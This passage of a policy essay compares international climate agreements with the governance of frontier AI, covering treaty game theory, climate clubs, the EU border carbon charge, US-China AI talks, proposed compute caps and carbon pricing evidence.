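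Loss and damage is the most sensitive subject, because paying for harm that has already happened looks like admitting liability. Rich countries resisted for decades before agreeing in 2022 to a fund with voluntary contributions. By late 2025 they had pledged about $790 million and paid in only part of it. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that the damage in developing countries would reach $290–580 billion a year by 2030. The fund invited its first requests in Belém, offering $250 million in total and at most $20 million per request. Carbon Brief calculated that the $20 million Nepal requested after its 2026 floods would cover 0.7% of their cost.

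Each side has a point about fairness, but the money also affects emissions, because some of the cuts pledged under the Paris Agreement depend on help from others. When finance falls short, governments that made such pledges have a reason to deliver only the cuts they promised unconditionally, and many of them stop trusting Europeans who ask for stronger wording.

### AI summits have no veto and little to veto

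Unlike climate summits, AI summits have no parent treaty, permanent secretariat or rules of procedure. The host decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and writes a statement that countries may sign or ignore.

| Summit | Who signed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm; a scientific review |
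| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, but not China | A promise to work on thresholds for severe risk; safety commitments from 16 companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China, but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 85 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | Voluntary schemes to spread AI tools and skills |

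No country can block an AI summit statement, so the AI summits have had no deadlock like the one in Antalya. But signing a statement commits a country to little. More countries signed as the summits' focus moved away from safety, and the United States signed again in Delhi, where the text contained no binding duties.

Host politics matter even more at AI summits than at a COP. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France an action summit and India an impact summit, and each changed the agenda to match. The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. A COP would at least have carried the item over to the next agenda, as it did with decision-making in Antalya. Companies also don't need spare badges to attend, because hosts invite them as participants. That is reasonable when the companies hold most of the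 knowledge, but it means few people attend whose job is to disagree with them.

The UN's Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to every member state. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the discussion, so governments don't have to negotiate a common text. This avoids a veto in the same way the AI summits do, and has the same weakness.

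### What poorer countries ask for

Most countries had little part in the early talks on AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at seven prominent international initiatives on governing AI and found that seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. At the UN and at the Delhi summit, poorer countries have mainly asked for affordable compute, training for their own specialists, AI that works in their languages, and a share of the economic gains. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a voluntary fund for this purpose and told the summit that the fund should start with $3 billion.

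The case for sharing is strong where small sums would make a large difference, as in languages that companies have no commercial reason to support. Sceptics answer that people everywhere can already use cheap or free models, and that subsidized chips would sit idle in countries with unreliable power. Sharing also conflicts with safety, because wider access to the most capable models gives more people the means to misuse them. That objection doesn't apply to training, or to ordinary uses in clinics and schools.

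Poorer countries claim climate finance partly as compensation from the countries that caused the damage. Nobody can yet show comparable harm from frontier AI, so their claim to compensation is weaker there, but they may have something to trade. When joining an AI agreement, they could promise not to shelter developers who want to escape its rules, and ask for compute and skills in return. Experience with the $100 billion climate finance pledge suggests that they should insist on settling the amount, the starting figure and the share of grants before they sign.

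### Should AI summits start with binding terms?

In *After Paris*, Jared Perlo (2025), then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI summits should be much more ambitious. He points out that governments at the first COP, in 1995, agreed to negotiate binding limits years before there was a strong scientific consensus that people were causing the warming. He urges governments to start serious talks on enforceable terms for AI at the next summit, so that draft text is ready when the risks become concrete. That summit, held in Delhi, produced no such talks or draft text.

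Perlo is right that governments needn't wait for scientists to agree. But his example also weakens his argument, because Kyoto lost its support in the US Senate over the exemption for developing countries agreed at that first COP. He says the negotiators misjudged what domestic politics would allow, and he dismisses the result as "the empty promises of Kyoto". Governments started early and got binding targets, but they didn't settle who had to accept them.

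He also acknowledges that a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, control frontier AI, and that national security matters more in their rivalry than it ever did in the climate dispute. Binding talks should therefore happen somewhere other than a summit of 85 countries, which can't bind the two that matter most. Any text all 85 accept will probably be as thin as the one from Delhi. The most useful part of his proposal is keeping a draft ready. Governments had signed the Vienna ozone convention two months before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, so they already had a forum for negotiating limits. AI negotiators could likewise draft clauses on accident reporting and outside testers' access that don't depend on how dangerous the next model turns out to be.

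## When does an agreement hold without anyone to enforce it?

Nobody can make a country sign a climate treaty or stay in it, as Canada's exit from Kyoto and the two American exits from Paris showed. Such a treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the 1990s, Scott Barrett, who later doubted that peer pressure would do much for the Paris pledges, worked out when that is possible.

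### Ten countries and a treaty

Suppose ten identical countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives all ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1. If z countries cut, the payoffs are:

payoff to a country that cuts = z − 3.5

payoff to a country that does not = z

A country's own cut costs it 3.5 and earns it 1, so without a treaty nobody cuts and everyone gets zero.

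| Countries that cut | Each of them gets | Each other country gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) models what happens when the countries can sign a treaty. It assumes that members choose together whatever is best for the group and keep their word, while each outsider looks after itself. Three members would lose 0.5 each by cutting, so they don't cut. Four members gain 0.5 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop cutting and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero, so no member leaves. A fifth country would get 1.5 by joining but gets 4 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at four members, and the world gains a total of 26 out of a possible 65. In general, the size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole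 number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country.

A treaty among all ten countries fails because the other nine would keep cutting emissions if one left. They would still gain 5.5 each by cutting, and the leaver would get 9 instead of 6.5. The nine could threaten to stop cutting if anyone left, but each would lose 5.5 by doing so, and the leaver can guess that they would renegotiate instead. Repeating the game year after year therefore doesn't help, but a penalty from outside the game, such as tariffs, keeps all ten in if a lone leaver would lose more than 2.5.

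The theory also implies that more countries join a treaty when there is less to gain from cooperating. If the cost of a cut is 9.5, all ten countries sign, but their total gain is only 5. If the cost is 1.5, full cooperation would produce a gain of 85, but the stable coalition shrinks to two countries and the gain to 17. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two other models to argue that such treaties can do little. Harstad (2024) writes in *On International Cooperation* that at most three countries take part under the cost and benefit curves economists use most often.

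Cheating is a smaller problem than leaving. The worst a member can do by cheating is behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters leaving also deters cheating. Kyoto fits this quite well, since Canada left and the members that stayed complied.

The model simplifies by assuming identical countries, an all-or-nothing choice, benefits that grow linearly, fully visible actions and no payments between governments. In practice, large countries keep more of the benefit of their own cuts, and payments can bring in reluctant countries. Harstad also shows that coalitions can grow when countries invest in green technology and choose how long a treaty lasts. A small group will prefer a short treaty, hoping more countries will join the next one. But countries invest less before a renegotiation, because a country that already has plenty of wind power can expect a stricter limit. The lower investment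 also hurts outsiders, so staying out becomes less attractive.

### Does fear of a catastrophe hold people together?

In this game every cut in emissions does the same amount of good. But the climate may have tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and a country that would suffer badly from crossing one might cut emissions out of self-interest.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this with 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip bought earned everyone in the group €0.05. Each player lost €15 unless the group bought enough chips to reach a threshold. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the game, but in most versions the players knew only a range, and a computer drew the exact figure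 after they had paid.

The theory predicts a sharp break when the range is about 15.8 chips wide. Within the range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 ÷ width, which saves its buyer an expected €15 ÷ width. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so buying up to the top of the range pays only if 15 ÷ width is more than 0.95, which requires a range narrower than that threshold.

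| Threshold | Groups sure to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

Outcomes worsened sharply where the theory predicted. In the 145–155 game, the six groups that did not contribute enough to guarantee safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the 140–160 game, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group ended in disaster.

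Real countries would start out uncertain and might get a warning later. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this in a ten-round version of the game with 240 people in groups of six. Some groups knew that they had to raise $120, and others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups got either a vague warning that narrowed the range to $84 to $156 or a precise one that narrowed it to $108 to $132. Nine in ten groups raised $120 when they knew the threshold, compared with three in ten uncertain groups that got no warning, four in ten that got the vague warning and seven in ten that got the precise one. With ten groups per version, the rise from three to seven could be chance, although the precise warning did clearly raise contributions in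 the second half. Only two of the ten groups that got the precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe, which would have cost each player $22 out of $40.

People in both experiments gave more than pure self-interest predicts. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, groups that faced an uncertain threshold without a warning raised about $101 on average, while the theory predicted about $11. Barrett's model therefore probably underestimates how much countries will do, but it correctly predicted that the effort would usually fall short. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is this uncertain, a treaty needs its own penalties, and they point to the ozone treaty.

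### How the ozone treaty kept everyone in

The Montreal Protocol banned its members from importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. Members then stopped buying outsiders' refrigerators and other products that contained CFCs. A country could avoid the ban without joining if it followed the same rules. The penalty for staying outside grew as more countries joined, because outsiders had fewer countries left to trade with. Almost 200 countries are now members, and members have hardly ever had to use the ban.

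The trade ban was only one of the reasons countries gave up CFCs. Barrett points out that the benefits of ending CFCs were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no others did. In the game, the cost of a cut was below 1 for those countries, so they needed no treaty. The ban mattered because it kept factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply and, after 1990, a fund that paid their additional costs. China and India joined only once governments had agreed on the fund. Because penalties, payments and cheap substitutes all encouraged countries to give up CFCs, it is hard to say how much the penalties would have achieved by themselves. Kyoto had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out.

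### A club with a tariff

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a penalty, which climate policy has lacked, for countries that don't join. Club members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach with a tax or a permit market, and all charge the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members. The tariff is flat, rather than based on the carbon in each product, because its aim is to get countries to join. A carbon-based tariff would miss most emissions, which come from producing goods and services that aren't exported. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal plants.

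He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. He also started the model with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, and the coalition collapsed every time.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at tariffs of about 2% |
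| $25 | 18% | All join at tariffs of about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff captures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a carbon price of $25 and without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside a club of rich countries. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. The scheme fails at $100 because the cost of membership rises steeply with the carbon price, while the harm from the tariff stays the same. A climate club could therefore deliver moderate cuts, but net zero would still depend on cheaper technology.

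Farid Farrokhi and Ahmad Lashkaripour have since built a more detailed trade model and found a similar contrast. In their model, border taxes proportional to carbon barely reduce world emissions, but a club that threatens outsiders with tariffs reduces them a great deal, provided the largest economies start it. Governments have tried only milder versions. The G7 founded the Climate Club in 2022, and dozens of countries have joined, but it has no tariff and mostly works on common standards for industries such as steel. The EU and the United States began talks on a joint steel club in 2021 but missed their 2023 deadline.

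Trade law is one obstacle. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have promised to treat each other's goods alike and to keep tariffs below agreed ceilings, and a flat tariff on countries outside the club would break both promises. Nordhaus accepts this and wants governments to amend the rules to allow the tariff and prohibit retaliation. But the countries facing the tariff would have to consent to the amendment, and those unwilling to join the club would have good reason to refuse. He assumes in his model that no country retaliates. He also warns that the danger to open trade is serious enough to count against the idea.

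Poorer countries object that a single carbon price ignores the UNFCCC's principle that richer countries should do more, and that it costs most where industry runs on coal. South Africa joined the club in only 45% of the cases with a tariff, against 83% for the EU, and was one of two regions that often lost from the scheme. Nordhaus would exempt countries below some level of income, but India and China would probably not qualify for long. An exemption also weakens the penalty, because polluting factories can move to the exempt countries.

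### Europe's border charge after one year

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is the closest thing now in force to a climate club's tariff, although it is the kind of carbon duty that Nordhaus thought too weak. The EU designed it for another purpose. The EU's carbon market makes factories buy a permit for each tonne they emit, but it used to give heavy industry most of its permits free so that production wouldn't move abroad. The border charge replaces those free permits (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*).

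Since January 2026, the EU's carbon border levy has required anyone who imports 50 tonnes or more a year of the goods it covers to account for the emissions from making them. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) lists steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizers, electricity and hydrogen. The importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of CO2e. The certificate price follows the average price at the EU's own permit auctions, according to the European Commission's *First CBAM certificate price is now available* (2026). For the first quarter of 2026 it was €75.36, according to the law firm McCann Fitzgerald.

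Importers pay far less than that at first. European producers will lose their free permits gradually, starting with 2.5% in 2026, and importers get a discount that matches the free permits that remain. Suppose making a tonne of imported steel emitted 2 tonnes of CO2 and the EU's benchmark for such steel is 1.4 tonnes. The importer can subtract 97.5% of the benchmark, which leaves about 0.64 tonnes and a charge of roughly €48, compared with €151 without the discount.

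The mechanism has not yet raised any revenue from certificates, which go on sale in February 2027. ICAP, a forum of governments with carbon markets, gives 30 September 2027 as the deadline for handing in certificates for 2026. In 2025 the European Commission expected the EU budget's share of the revenue to be about €1.4 billion a year, which is small compared with the trade involved.

Other governments have mostly responded by complaining and bargaining. Russia opened a case at the WTO in May 2025. The United States obtained a promise of "additional flexibilities" in a trade deal that August. India's trade minister threatened to retaliate, but India concluded a trade deal with the EU in January 2026 without winning an exemption. The charge has been light so far, so these reactions are little guide to what governments will do when importers start paying the full amount.

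The EU's carbon border charge (CBAM) encourages other countries to price carbon because importers can deduct any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. A government that charges its own steelmakers €20 a tonne keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026) reports that the detailed rules, issued in November, explicitly include Türkiye's new emissions trading system. Türkiye sells a large part of its exports to the EU and is probably the clearest case of a country adopting a carbon price partly in response to the charge. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Brazil and India have passed laws to create carbon markets, but all three had been working on these markets for other reasons too.

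The EU's carbon border charge is expanding to more countries and products. *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that both countries will apply the charge from January 2027. *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (Silva, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to add 417 products made from the covered materials, starting in 2028, with an emergency brake for price spikes. Without this extension, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by shipping finished goods instead of steel. A foreign steelmaker can still send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which lowers the charge without lowering emissions. The poorest countries also pay the charge, and the money goes to the EU.

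### Two players and a prize

Frontier AI has far fewer players than climate change, which should make agreement easier. Suppose that only two countries can build the most capable models. A country that holds back a dangerous project loses 1.5 but gives both countries a safety benefit of 1. If both hold back, each gains 0.5. If one stops holding back, the other would have a net loss of 0.5 by continuing alone, so it stops too and both get zero. Neither country therefore gains by leaving an agreement that covers them both. Barrett shows that two players can always sustain full cooperation in this way.

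But a country that races ahead in AI may also win a private prize, P, such as a military advantage or control of a large market. It would then get P instead of zero by leaving the agreement, and 0.5 by staying, so the agreement fails if P exceeds 0.5. Climate policy has no prize of this kind, since burning more coal doesn't give a country a lasting lead over its rivals.

The prize for leaving an agreement is whatever remains after the rival responds. If the other country notices at once and races too, there may be little to win. If it takes six months to notice, the country that left may be too far ahead to catch. An agreement therefore depends heavily on whether each side can see what the other is doing. A penalty for leaving offsets the prize one for one. With a prize of 2, the agreement still holds if the penalty is more than 1.5.

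Governments may also disagree about what they would gain or lose by holding back. A government that believed an uncontrolled model would harm its own people first would hold back even without a treaty, as industrial countries would have done with CFCs, but one that thought the danger exaggerated would see only the benefits of going ahead. Fear of a shared catastrophe is unlikely to make them all hold back, because nobody knows how capable a model must be before it endangers everyone. In the experiments, cooperation collapsed with much less uncertainty than that.

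### Could chips be the penalty?

A club needs something valuable that it can deny to outsiders without much harm to its members. Nordhaus had to use trade penalties for his climate club, but an AI club may be able to withhold the chips that AI depends on. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own rules on equipment the next year.

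These controls show that a small group of countries can withhold chips, but they don't work like a climate club. A country can end Nordhaus's tariff by adopting the carbon price, but China can't end the chip controls by accepting safety rules. The controls may therefore slow China's developers, but they give China no reason to cooperate. They also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken the penalty over time, and they cost the countries that impose them money. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

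To recruit members, a coalition could offer chips to any country that accepted outside testing and reported accidents. That would probably attract countries that want to use AI but can't make the hardware, and poorer countries have already been asking for compute. The offer would do less to hold the United States, which is home to the leading chip designers and could hardly be cut off from its own supply. The two strongest countries would have to restrain each other. Some researchers propose chips that stop working unless every member keeps supplying a digital key, so that any member could halt the others' training. Governments would then have almost nothing to gain by leaving, but they would have to trust the hardware and give a rival the power to stop their training.

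### What governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. An incident channel could still help each side learn sooner what had gone wrong on the other. Neither government has accepted a limit that it might later want to break, so the talks haven't yet tested whether such a limit would hold.

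The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, has wider aims but lacks members it needs. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web reported that the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. Such a text would be stable because it requires little, so nobody gains much by leaving, and it withholds nothing from those who stay out.

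### Terms for leaving

A serious limit on AI would need rules for lifting it, since most governments also want the benefits of better models. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) works out such rules for an agreement between China and the NATO countries to cap the compute used to train a model. He compared treaties on nuclear, biological and naval weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None defined the conditions under which its purpose would count as achieved. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

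Finke recommends that the cap last five years. Meanwhile, a new organization would propose conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw on its own because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

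Finke based the notice period on building times. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. This timing protects members against outsiders but makes them more vulnerable to one another. A member that planned to leave could prepare quietly, give notice and start training before its rivals had built anything, which makes leaving more rewarding. A longer notice period would reduce that danger, and Finke would drop the right to leave if no outsider could build frontier AI.

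The fixed term creates a similar problem. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the cap to expire would spend its last years preparing to race. A country that expects its rivals to prepare has less to lose by starting early. If the cap continued until members agreed to raise it, there would be no expiry date to prepare for, but governments unsure of their own future interests might refuse to sign. Exit terms probably matter less than what a country loses by leaving. The ozone convention lets members leave on much the same terms as the Paris Agreement, and no country has left.

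## Have carbon prices or cheap clean technology cut more emissions, and could compute be priced?

Whatever a government has promised in a treaty, it still has to get its companies and households to emit less. It can make pollution more expensive or help make clean alternatives cheaper. Economists have mostly recommended a price on pollution, but solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have become so cheap that many people now give them more of the credit for cutting emissions.

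### Setting a price or setting a quantity

A carbon tax charges companies a fixed amount for each tonne they emit, and they decide how much to emit. Under cap-and-trade, the government limits total emissions and divides that total into permits, and companies set the price by trading them.

Suppose two firms emit 10 tonnes each and the government wants to halve the total. Cutting emissions costs the first firm 20 a tonne and the second firm 60. The government could order each firm to cut 5 tonnes, or give each firm 5 one-tonne permits and let them trade.

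| | Equal cuts | Trading at a price of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with cheap cuts | Cuts 5 tonnes for 100 | Cuts 10 tonnes for 200 and sells 5 permits for 200 |
| Firm with expensive cuts | Cuts 5 tonnes for 300 | Cuts nothing and buys 5 permits for 200 |
| Cost to both together | 400 | 200 |

Trading halves the total cost of the cuts, and both firms are better off. A tax of 40 a tonne would produce the same cuts, because cutting a tonne costs the first firm less than the tax and the second firm more. But the government has to set the tax at roughly the right level. At 15 neither firm would cut anything, and at 65 both would stop emitting.

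Governments never know companies' costs exactly, and the two policies go wrong in different ways. If cuts turn out to be more expensive than expected, a tax keeps the price steady and lets emissions exceed the plan, while a cap holds emissions down and lets the price jump. The economist Martin Weitzman worked out which error does more harm in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). In simplified form, his result is:

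expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how steeply the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as firms cut more, and b is how steeply the benefit of cutting one more tonne falls. A tax is better if c is larger than b, and a cap is better if b is larger. In the example, c is small because each firm's costs are flat, so a slightly wrong tax misses the target badly.

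For climate change this reasoning favours a tax in most years. One year's emissions add so little warming that the year's last tonne does almost the same damage as its first, so b is close to zero. Near a tipping point b would be large, and a cap would be safer if governments knew where that point was. Governments have mostly chosen trading anyway, partly because they can win over industry by giving it free permits. Many also mix the two methods, as California does by setting a minimum and a maximum price for its permits.

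### Europe's carbon market

The EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, large ships. Together they produce about 40% of the EU's emissions. Governments issued too many permits at first and gave nearly all of them away. The first audited figures, published in April 2006, showed that companies had emitted less than their permits allowed, and the permit price halved within days.

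| Date | Approximate price per tonne | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2006 | €30 | Companies expected a shortage |
| End of 2007 | Nearly zero | Companies had spare permits that they could not use after that year |
| Mid-2008 | €28 | A tighter second period had begun |
| April 2013 | Under €3 | Recession and cheap foreign credits had created a new surplus |
| February 2023 | €100 | The EU had withdrawn surplus permits and tightened the cap |
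| Early 2026 | €75 | Prices had fallen back after a rise |

By 2013 companies held about 2.1 billion spare permits, more than a year's worth of emissions. They had also bought more than a billion credits from projects abroad, many of them doubtful credits from Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism. The EU first postponed some auctions and then, in 2019, opened a Market Stability Reserve. When the number of spare permits rises above 833 million, the EU withholds permits equal to up to 24% of that number from later auctions and places them in the reserve. In 2023 it began cancelling most of the permits in the reserve.

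The EU carbon price still moves a lot. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, reports that the price fell 29% over three months in early 2026. Such a price is little help to a company deciding whether to build a steel mill that will run for forty years, which is one practical argument for a tax.

Emissions in the sectors covered by the EU carbon market have fallen by about half since 2005, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*. They fell by 1.3% in 2025, and the EU's target is a 62% fall from 2005 levels by 2030. Much of the fall so far would have happened without the market. The Brussels Times' *EU power, industry emissions fall as carbon trading system expands* attributes part of the large drop in 2024 to new wind and solar power, most of which governments had subsidized,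 and part to a shift from coal to gas. Emissions from German industrial plants in the market fell by 5.5% in 2025, but Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, attributes this largely to a weak economy.

Researchers who try to isolate the market's own effect find much smaller cuts. Bayer and Aklin's 3.8% is at the low end, partly because they measured the cut against emissions from the whole economy. Antoine Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans compared factories in the market with similar ones just too small to be included, and found that the market cut emissions by about 10% between 2005 and 2012, with no significant harm to profits or jobs. Jonathan Colmer and colleagues found that French manufacturers in the market cut their emissions by 14–16% without producing less. Nearly all these data come from years when a permit cost less than €30, so they may understate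 the market's effect since then.

In 2013 Britain began charging power stations a carbon tax on top of the EU's permit price. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to about 5% in 2018, and the last coal plant closed in 2024. Marion Leroutier compared Britain with a "synthetic twin" built from other European countries, much as Almer and Winkler did for Kyoto. She estimated that the power sector emitted 20–26% less a year between 2013 and 2017 than it would have without the tax. Britain had idle gas plants that could replace coal, so the same tax would probably cut emissions less in a country without them.

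### Carbon prices around the world

Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues (2024) combined 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and markets in the largest meta-analysis so far. At least 17 of the 21 had reduced emissions, with statistically significant cuts of between 5% and 21%. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and after correcting for this the team put the range at 4–15%. An earlier review by the political scientist Jessica Green found that most schemes cut emissions by only 0–2% a year. The two results are closer than they look, since a cut of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade. Both reviews show that carbon prices reduce emissions, but at the prices governments have charged so far, the cuts fall far short of net zero.

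Carbon prices are low compared with the damage emissions cause. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon taxes and markets, which cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions at an average of nearly $21 a tonne, up from about $10 in 2016. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of CO2 does about $190 of damage. Polluters pay less than $21 on average because governments still give away so many permits. Carbon pricing raised $107 billion in 2025, or roughly $6.50 for each tonne covered.

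Voters have turned against several of these charges. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, and France froze its fuel tax in 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests. Canada charged households for the carbon in their fuel and returned most of the money in regular rebates, which exceeded what most families paid directly. The charge still became unpopular, and the government abolished it from April 2025. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that the world's carbon tax revenue fell by 20% that year, largely because Canada ended this charge. Canada kept its carbon price for industry, which voters don't see when they buy fuel.

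### The case for cheap technology

The cost of electricity from a new large solar farm fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, and from a new onshore wind farm by about 70%. Batteries fell by about as much as solar. Engineers describe such falls with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost drops each time total production to date doubles:

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

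For decades, the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, therefore bring the cost down to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. The cost of wind power has fallen less with each doubling, and nuclear power has often become more expensive as countries built more of it.

Governments subsidized much of the early production. A German law of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar electricity for twenty years at about 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the market price, and households paid the difference through their bills. Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet German demand, with cheap loans and land from Chinese authorities, and from 2011 China also paid a guaranteed price for solar electricity. China now makes more than 80% of the world's solar panels. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika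 Trancik (2018) estimated that policies that enlarged the market account for about 60% of the fall in the cost of panels between 1980 and 2012.

Germany's solar subsidies were a poor bargain if one counts only German emissions. Under the EU's cap, a German solar farm freed permits that a Polish coal plant could use, so before the reserve existed it may not have cut Europe's total emissions. Most of the benefit went to countries like India and Pakistan, which later bought panels at a tenth of the old price. The strongest argument for subsidizing technology is that a government that pays for learning helps every country, including those that will never tax carbon. Subsidies are no safer from politicians than taxes are, and in 2025 the US Congress cut back most of the clean energy support it had passed three years earlier. But manufacturers keep what they have learned after the subsidies end.

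Defenders of limits reply that regulation created the solar market. Grid operators bought solar power because the law required them to, and Germany passed that law partly to meet its climate targets. Carmakers developed electric models under rules that limited the average emissions of the cars they sold. The carbon price accounts for little of this. Raphael Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the EU's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by about 10% among the companies it covered, but raised Europe's total by only about 1%.

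Cheap clean power also doesn't by itself close coal plants that are already paid for. Solar power grew enormously in the 2010s, but global fossil CO2 emissions kept rising because much of the new electricity met new demand.

To compare whole packages of policy, Annika Stechemesser and colleagues searched the emissions records of 41 countries for sudden drops that economic growth, population and weather could not explain, then looked for policies introduced around the same time. Their study, published in *Science* in 2024, covered about 1,500 policies but could link only 63 drops to them. Most of these drops followed a combination of measures, and subsidies or bans seldom produced a large drop unless a tax or price came with them. The method is better suited to measuring the effect of prices than of falling technology costs, because it detects abrupt changes within one country, and cheap solar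 cut emissions gradually and mostly outside the countries that paid to develop it.

Worldwide, cheap clean technology has probably cut more emissions than carbon prices have, since most emissions still carry no price. The evidence for pricing is firmer, and it comes from places where researchers can compare emissions with and without a price. Economic theory also suggests using both. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2012 that a government faces two problems, pollution that nobody pays for and inventions that rivals copy, and can address them more cheaply with both a carbon tax and a research subsidy than with either alone.

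### Permits for compute

Several writers want to put a similar price on compute, for reasons that range from preventing catastrophe to replacing income tax. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes that a regulator cap the total compute used for the largest training runs over a period and auction permits for it. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. A run of 100 units of compute would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 at 1.5. If a permit cost $1 million, the safer developer would pay $70 million less for the same run.

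Developers could trade permits, inspectors would check them at random, and the revenue would help poorer countries pay for auditors. Christoph chose compute because cloud companies already meter and bill it. He accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split a run to stay below the threshold. He overstates the effect of the EU's market by implying that a tighter cap produced the whole fall of roughly 47% in covered emissions. In causal studies, the market accounts for only a fraction of that fall.

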